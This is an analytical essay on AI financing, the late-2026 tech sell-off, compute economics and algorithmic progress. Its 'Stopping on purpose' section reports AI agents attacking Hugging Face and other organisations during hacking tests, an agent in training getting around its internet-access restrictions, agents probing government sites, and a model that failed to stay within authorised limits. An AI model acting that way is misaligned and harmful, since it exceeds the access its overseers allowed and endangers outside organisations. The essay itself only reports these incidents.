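Some bankers evidently had similar thoughts. ServerNews' *Broadcom договорилась с банками о кредитах на $63 млрд*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that Broadcom's chief executive spent almost two months persuading banks to lend. Several grew nervous in the final weeks and confirmed only after he agreed to higher interest and gave further assurances about the guarantee.

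In SpaceX's simpler version, an affiliate of Apollo will buy servers with Nvidia chips and lease them to SpaceX for five years from the first half of 2027, with about $40 billion of principal to repay. Unlike smaller cloud companies, SpaceX has a rocket and satellite business to support its payments. Elon Musk said in October that it had become hard to borrow without substantial revenue from outside AI data centres, and that more than 200 smaller firms could struggle, according to Financial Express' *Meta's $95 billion AI bet*. He is not a neutral source, because he competes with those firms.

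Meta chose to sell shares instead. It first announced a plan to raise up to $95 billion, then increased it to $97.5 billion a day later. *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI* lists the parts: $25 billion of ordinary shares, $12.5 billion of preferred shares that holders can convert into ordinary ones, and up to $60 billion more in shares that Meta can sell gradually at market prices from early 2027. Selling shares is safer for Meta than borrowing if AI disappoints, because shareholders have no right to get their money back by a fixed date. But it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller share of future profits.

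Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom offered to buy up to $5 billion of the new shares. Because Meta buys chips from them, this again raised worries about circular financing, but $5 billion is only about 5% of the share sale. A bigger question is how often Meta can sell this much stock. It has promised to spend about $825 billion in future years, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026). At the end of September it held $82 billion of cash and securities, about the same as its long-term debt, and it has warned investors that it will need hundreds of billions more.

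### The autumn fall

Investors began to object in late October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it published its results, the company's worst trading day ever, although Google Cloud had more than doubled its revenue. Amazon's shares fell about 7%. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) put the combined loss in market value of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $900 billion and attributed it to worries about cash flow and returns.

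A wider fall came on 5 November, when the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost 5.5%. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm* (2026) listed traders' reasons. Interest rates were rising, AI companies seemed to be taking on debt faster than they gained revenue, and the chipmaker Qualcomm had issued a weak forecast. The Democrats had also just won control of Congress, which made investors expect tighter rules on AI, and some states were considering limits on new data centres.

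Later in the month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and soon returned. Nvidia's shares ended November down 24.5%, while the Nasdaq lost 2.7%, its worst November in 18 years, according to 中财网's *AI可持续疑虑重创科技股 11月成18年最差* (2026). The sell-off had started before Huang left. The chief market strategist of the investment firm Man Group thought the elections and interest rates were the main causes and Huang's departure was secondary.

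Shares in the companies that place the largest orders fell little in November. Near the end of the month, 聯合新聞網's *黃仁勳復職也沒用？* reported that Amazon and Meta were roughly flat for the month and Alphabet was down only 2.4%. The memory maker Sandisk had lost nearly half its value, Nebius 45% and CoreWeave 22%. So investors seem to have doubted the suppliers and the indebted builders more than the companies with large profits from other businesses.

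Lenders' doubts affect construction more than share prices do. Hindustan Times' *Wall Street Can’t Seem to Find Its Footing* reported that CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 traded at about 72 cents on the dollar in late November. If CoreWeave repays in full, a buyer at that price gains 28 cents by 2031, or roughly 7% a year on top of the interest. CoreWeave would presumably have to offer a similar return on new loans, and at such rates many data centres wouldn't earn enough to repay them. Lenders also demanded higher premiums from Oracle and SpaceX.

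CoreWeave gave the clearest sign of a change in plans. It suggested that it would slow its borrowing, according to Boursorama's *Les fluctuations brutales du marché de l'IA en novembre*, and its shares recovered somewhat. Meta had instead enlarged its share sale in October, days after its stock fell 7%. Anthropic completed its record listing during the November turmoil, though its shares briefly fell below the offer price within a week.

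The hyperscalers issued their latest forecasts before the November fall, so those forecasts don't show whether it changed their plans for 2027. Cutting spending quickly would be difficult anyway because they have signed so many contracts. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September. More expensive capital should affect the orders of companies like CoreWeave first, and may not affect the world's supply of compute until 2028.

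### Could the world afford far more?

Some economists who study AI think the world is spending much too little on it. Epoch AI's GATE is a computer model of how investment in AI might change the world economy. The model has three connected parts, described in *GATE* (2025). The first converts dollars of investment into effective compute, allowing for limits on how fast AI can grow. The second estimates how many of the economy's tasks that compute can automate. The third calculates how automation affects output, consumption and further investment. The extra output can then pay for more compute.

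Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that the best level of investment for 2025 in GATE's simulations was $25 trillion. That was about a fifth of world output and 50 times the $500 billion promised for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. The figure is so large because, in the simulations, output grows explosively if AI can eventually do most work, and reaching that point sooner is worth giving up a fifth of that year's income.

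Nobody could have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. A gigawatt of data centre capacity costs $50 billion, so the money would buy 500 gigawatts, but the world was adding only 20 to 30 a year in early 2026. Most of the money would have gone into higher prices for the same chips. The $25 trillion figure is better read as a measure of how valuable AI would be if the model's assumptions about automation hold, and investors disagree about those assumptions.

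Epoch AI concedes that no single model can include every bottleneck. It also warns that modellers who keep adding bottlenecks until the answer looks reasonable may be forcing the result they wanted. That warning is fair, but the $25 trillion figure still has little evidence behind it. The results led Epoch AI to consider explosive growth possible in more scenarios than it had before.

GATE also calculates how much investment would be best for the world, but a company invests only if it can keep enough of the gain. If competition passes most of the benefit of AI to customers, private investment can stay far below that level without anyone making a mistake. So even if GATE is correct, it does not predict that this investment will happen.

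### When cheaper AI means more spending

Efficiency gains could reduce the need for this money. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and many commentators concluded in early 2025 that demand for AI chips would fall. Epoch AI argued instead that cheaper AI would raise total spending on compute.

The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI from other things, such as human labour, when AI gets cheaper. In the standard textbook model with a constant elasticity *σ*, spending on AI relative to everything else changes in proportion to:

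> (relative price of AI)<sup>1 − *σ*</sup>

The table applies this to a halving of AI's price. Both results are relative to the rest of the economy.

| Elasticity *σ* | AI bought | Spending on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4× | 0.7× |
| 1 | 2× | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8× | 1.4× |
| 2 | 4× | 2× |

Buyers always get more AI when it is cheaper. They spend more on it only if the elasticity is above one.

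Other markets don't settle which case applies. Epoch AI points out that most studies of modern energy markets find that greater efficiency lowers total energy consumption. More efficient cars, for example, mostly save fuel. This is the opposite of the often-cited Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total consumption of it.

Computing became more than a trillion times cheaper between 1945 and 2006. Spending on it rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000. That share fell after the dot-com crash even though computers kept getting cheaper, probably because most people who wanted a computer already had one and had little use for a second.

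Epoch AI thinks AI can escape this pattern because it may replace workers, not just other machines. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and spending on computing hardware was about 0.6% when the essay appeared. If AI could do all human work, businesses would have reason to spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages, about a hundred times what they spent on computing hardware then. Better algorithms would speed this up by making larger training runs worth their cost and AI's work affordable to more customers.

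Epoch AI's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms became more efficient. This rules out the claim that efficiency always reduces spending. It doesn't measure the elasticity of demand, because AI got better as well as cheaper, and because companies buy chips for the demand they expect, which may not come.

Figures on customers are more useful. Hindustan Times reported that the number of organisations paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from under 1,000 to almost 12,000 in twelve months, and that about 250 of them pay at least $10 million. Anthropic's half-year revenue grew 14-fold, not much faster than the number of these large customers. That could mean most of the growth comes from new buyers, as it once did with phones. If so, growth will slow once most large companies have signed up. But the count also includes existing customers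 that raised their spending from, say, $20,000 to $200,000, so some of the increase must come from businesses finding more work for AI. Spending per customer after two or three years would be a better test of whether AI is replacing labour.

It is harder to tell whether customers make money from AI. By some estimates, Nvidia and Micron alone accounted for a third of the profit growth of America's 500 largest listed companies in the third quarter. The clearest gains have therefore gone to companies that sell AI hardware, not to those that use AI. This is normal early in an investment boom, and users may take years to reorganise their work. But the evidence for the elasticity above one, on which the optimistic case depends, still comes more from orders than from customers' profits.

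### When developers are the demand

Defenders of the finance view argue that if Anthropic and OpenAI generate much of the demand for data centres, the money that the economy puts behind AI depends on how those two companies are doing, so it would no longer be a separate limit on them. Anthropic's compute spending, which Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* tracks, is growing fourfold a year, far faster than the hyperscalers' capex.

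The growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending accounts for an estimated 19 to 28% of the eight companies' $973 billion. On Dylan Patel's figures, a gigawatt costs about $50 billion to build and rents for $10–15 billion a year, so each extra dollar of yearly rent requires $3.30 to $5 of construction. OpenAI planned to raise its compute spending by about $34 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's will rise by at least $21 billion if its last quarter is no smaller than its third. Together, that is about $55 billion more rent, which requires $180–280 billion of construction. Patel estimates that the two companies take about 30% of the compute added in 2026, which is only slightly above this range.

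Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon equals 19% of the $578 billion that customers have agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud.

So the reply is partly right. Two companies account for perhaps a quarter of the growth, and more if Patel is right about 2027, but most of the building in 2026 still serves someone else. Meta spends about $140 billion, mainly on its own products. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can keep building for a while after a bad year at Anthropic, because their advertising, shopping and software businesses still earn money.

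That protection is weaker than the size of those companies suggests, because they deal with Anthropic in several ways. If Anthropic's sales fell sharply, Amazon would lose rent, resale fees and much of the value of its investment. Google would be in a similar position, and Broadcom's guarantees could come due in the same year.

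## 2025 and 2026: progress and delay that money and chips do not explain

GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. This fits poorly with both views, which differ on what limits the supply of compute but share the assumption that better models come from more of it.

### Smaller training runs, longer answers

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers divide their training compute. A language model learns to predict text in pre-training and is then made useful in post-training. Until 2024, pre-training usually took about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning on a larger scale to train "reasoning models", which write out many intermediate steps before they answer.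 Epoch AI estimates that this let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. If a model had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training, the new methods could match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, more training data and more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

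Pre-training still worked, but developers had found cheaper ways to improve their models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, scored on or above that trend.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on research compute nearly doubled, to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

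Progress in these years didn't follow the size of training runs. Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.35 a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. Reasoning models can't fully explain this acceleration, because the first one came out some months after April 2024. The date is also uncertain, and the method detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none.

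Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that gains from reasoning training would soon become too expensive. He used OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models, in which letting a model write 100 times as much before answering raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times the training compute. By other estimates, 1,000 times the inference compute improved a model about as much as 100 times the pre-training compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. From these figures, Ord concluded that a step of that size would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

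On the same figures, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning has about the same effect as a 2.2-fold increase in pre-training (10<sup>1/3</sup>). Whether that is good value depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer already does.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training compute | Total training compute after a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning | Total for the same gain from pre-training |
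|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09× | 2.1× |
| 13% | 2.0× | 2.0× |
| 100% | 5.5× | 1.6× |

The early gains cost very little because developers started close to the first row. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the last row, and Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind. Longer answers would then be the main way to turn compute into capability, and they cost money every time someone uses the model. If a model writes 30 times as much, each answer costs about 30 times as much to produce. Such progress depends heavily on a developer's whole stock of chips, even when its training runs stay small.

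Ord's figures come from a few charts, mostly about mathematics, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from some of the axes. Epoch AI was more optimistic, estimating that tripling post-training compute had been at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. By Ord's figures, it would be worth only a 1.4-fold increase in pre-training compute. One reader rejected the premise that pre-training now gave much worse returns. If that reader is right, developers who reach the last row of the table can go back to larger pre-training runs. Epoch AI expected them to do so within about a year, because post-training was growing too fast to remain a small part of total compute.

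No slowdown had appeared by September 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as Ho and colleagues on a different scale. GPT-6 Astra, released thirteen months later, scored 167. That is a gain of about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14 that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Reasoning training is one example of growing algorithmic efficiency, which means that newer methods need less compute to reach the same result. To measure it, Ho and colleagues separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

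> capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* from three families of Llama models. Within a family, Meta used the same methods at several sizes, so differences in capability should come from compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year:

> *e*<sup>0.297 / 0.168</sup> ≈ 6

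Each year, developers therefore needed about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. The plausible range for this sixfold yearly gain is 1 to 50, mainly because *k* differs between the three model families. The estimate is fourfold a year using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone.

By the same estimates, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year over the whole period, and would have risen by about 0.3 a year if training compute had stayed fixed. Better methods therefore account for a little over half of the progress, though this is a rough estimate, with a range from about a fifth to nine-tenths. On the central estimate, budgets and chip supply explain only about half of the progress, unless they also produce the better methods.

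MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure for a different quantity. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of several capability levels, its analysis tracked the models that set new records for reaching that level with the least training compute. The median improvement was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was 60-fold. The forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Matching a level that someone else has already reached is easier than reaching it first. A critic also pointed out that developers increasingly tune models to the tests, and that reasoning models need more inference, which a count of training compute leaves out.

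The table adds three other estimates. An earlier study led by Anson Ho covered pre-training from 2012 to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct that study's result from known inventions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the literature. Its figure for the whole training process appears in the survey in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

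| Estimate | What became more efficient | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023, from known inventions | 2.1× |
| Ho's earlier study | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | about 3× |
| Ho and colleagues | Training the most capable models | 6× (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | The whole training process | 10× |
| MIRI | Reaching a level already reached, 2023 to 2025 | 16× to 60× |

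Even estimates that agree may not confirm each other. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that costs halve every six to eight months. Two are about the cost of training, while the third is about the price of running a model, which has fallen mostly because developers train small models on the output of large ones.

Multiplying such gains over several years can also exaggerate progress. Nesov compared the problem to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears in the third. If the farm began with one basket of each, its total has grown tenfold, from three baskets to 30, but multiplying the yearly gains would suggest a thousandfold increase. Similarly, one year's methods may improve a model's general knowledge and the next year's only its mathematics.

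Improvements to a single task can also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues tested inventions one at a time and found efficiency gains that, multiplied together, came to 21.7 times. A model that used all of the inventions was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old one.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the largest improvements depend on how much compute a developer has. They trained small models, with at most 29 million parameters, and removed modern features to see how much more compute the models then needed. Most features saved less than half the compute. The main exception was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, after 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

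If this advantage keeps growing at the same rate, the switch to Transformers was worth a factor of about 350 at the compute budgets of 2023. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 when they learned to divide compute better between larger models and more text, and that gain also depends on scale. Everything else contributed 2.6:

> 352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. At only 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, all the inventions of those eleven years may have added up to about a 20-fold gain.

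This makes good methods hard to recognise without a lot of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that is twice as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and a thousand times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. A researcher who could run only the smaller test might reasonably ignore it.

If past progress worked this way, much of what people credit to better algorithms was a return on larger budgets, and slower compute growth would slow algorithmic progress too. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The factor of 350 extrapolates results from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning training. Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation, which is that researchers may have invented methods that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If compute were fixed,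 they would have a reason to look for methods that use it better, as university laboratories already do.

### Can research labour replace compute?

Developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. If additional researchers, human or AI, could replace some of those experiments, a developer with few chips could keep up by hiring.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive. The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If a developer can tell from a small test whether an idea works, it can run more tests as it gets more chips, and researchers will be the scarce input. If the test has to be close to full size, extra researchers will mostly wait for chips. The Transformer's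 growing advantage suggests that at least some of the most valuable ideas need large tests.

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either alone would speed progress only a little but doubling both would speed it a lot, neither can replace the other.

METR tested what happens when a developer buys more AI labour. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' result comes from a single run on one narrow task, but it fits the idea that they quickly use up the easy improvements.

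AI systems might nevertheless improve AI research enough to change the pace of the whole field. Cunningham and colleagues asked when this process would become *self-sustaining*, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. In their simplest model, the product of three numbers has to exceed one:

> return to research × research effort gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

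They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They used 6.5 for the last number, which is the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index when efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The middle number therefore has to be at least 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15%.

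Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Its Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's Mythos model made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09), well below 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2 to 4% per point.

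The requirement stays near 15% even if algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, rather than threefold. Their estimate is higher partly because compute raises capability less in their data. The two differences nearly cancel, so better algorithms add about 7 index points a year in both sets of figures. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress would appear to lower the requirement to about 9%, the same as the optimistic estimate, but it would leave out the smaller effect of compute.

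The calculation describes an average since early 2025, and the effect is probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. The simple model also leaves out money. If better models earn more revenue and that pays for more compute, progress could sustain itself even when the effect on research alone is too weak to sustain it, though Cunningham and colleagues expect this process to be slower.

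Automated research therefore doesn't yet free developers from chip limits. It also adds a large new use for chips, because AI systems that do research run on the same hardware as experiments and the models that serve paying customers.

### Developers with a tenth of the compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If clever methods could easily replace compute, some developer that spent as little as MiniMax or Zhipu should have taken the lead.

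The followers have not caught up with the leading developers, but they stay surprisingly close. Epoch AI found a roughly constant lag both for Chinese developers and for developers that publish their models. Its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* suggests that it usually takes less than a year for new capabilities to reach models that anyone can run on a personal computer.

A short, constant lag is what one would expect even if the followers had no special advantage. Suppose that every developer's training compute grows fourfold a year and that better methods triple its value. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present position once its own effective compute has grown tenfold:

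> ln 10 / ln(4 × 3) = 2.30 / 2.48 ≈ 0.93 years

The lag is eleven months as long as the compute gap stays tenfold. If imitation reduces the effective gap to threefold, the lag falls to about five months.

Epoch AI thinks imitation probably has an effect of about that size. Copying published or rumoured ideas helps somewhat. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But rich developers can copy poor ones too, and developers still have to test an idea even when they know it works. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

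Training on a rival's output, often called distillation, helps the followers more. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from Claude. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens this way. About 4 billion were enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's output, scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8%. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

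Differences in pre-training compute can be much larger than tenfold. A commenter on *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimated that DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 used 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. That gap exaggerates DeepSeek's and Moonshot's efficiency, because GPT-4.5 used unusually large amounts of compute for its level of capability.

So a large difference in compute seems to determine who can lead, but a twofold difference, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025, doesn't seem to. Poorer developers also benefit from discoveries that richer ones paid for, so they would have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. Epoch AI credits Google and OpenAI with developing modern Transformer-based language models and reasoning models.

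### Stopping on purpose

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training even though they had money and working chips. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and the company reported on 31 August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

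OpenAI paused work again in September, this time more broadly, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. The company halted other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when confident in its additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government sites. According to Reuters, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

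Neither view of AI progress would have predicted these decisions. Anthropic held more than $130 billion at the time, and OpenAI's chips were already running. The pauses show that a developer can slow down for reasons unrelated to its budget or compute, but they probably had little effect on the frontier.

At 14 index points a year, two weeks of progress adds about half a point. The index can't reveal a delay that short, because Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than the model immediately before it, and Epoch AI's estimate for one older model changed by 0.4 between editions. GPT-6 Astra's above-trend score isn't evidence that the August pause was harmless, since much of the work on the model was presumably done earlier. A longer interruption would also take time to detect. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method needed two to three months of new models to detect even a doubling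 in the pace of progress.

Meanwhile, other developers carried on. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it led one widely used index by the end of the month. A developer that pauses alone mostly lets a rival move ahead, which is presumably why Dario Amodei called that month for the industry to coordinate its pace. If all the leading developers stopped improving their models for six months, they would forgo about 7 points on the index, or two-fifths of the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. New chips would keep arriving during the pause, so developers could make up part of that loss afterwards.

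Local opposition can cause delays that money doesn't easily remove, and these delays affect the supply of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of what the eight largest builders planned to spend in 2026 alone.
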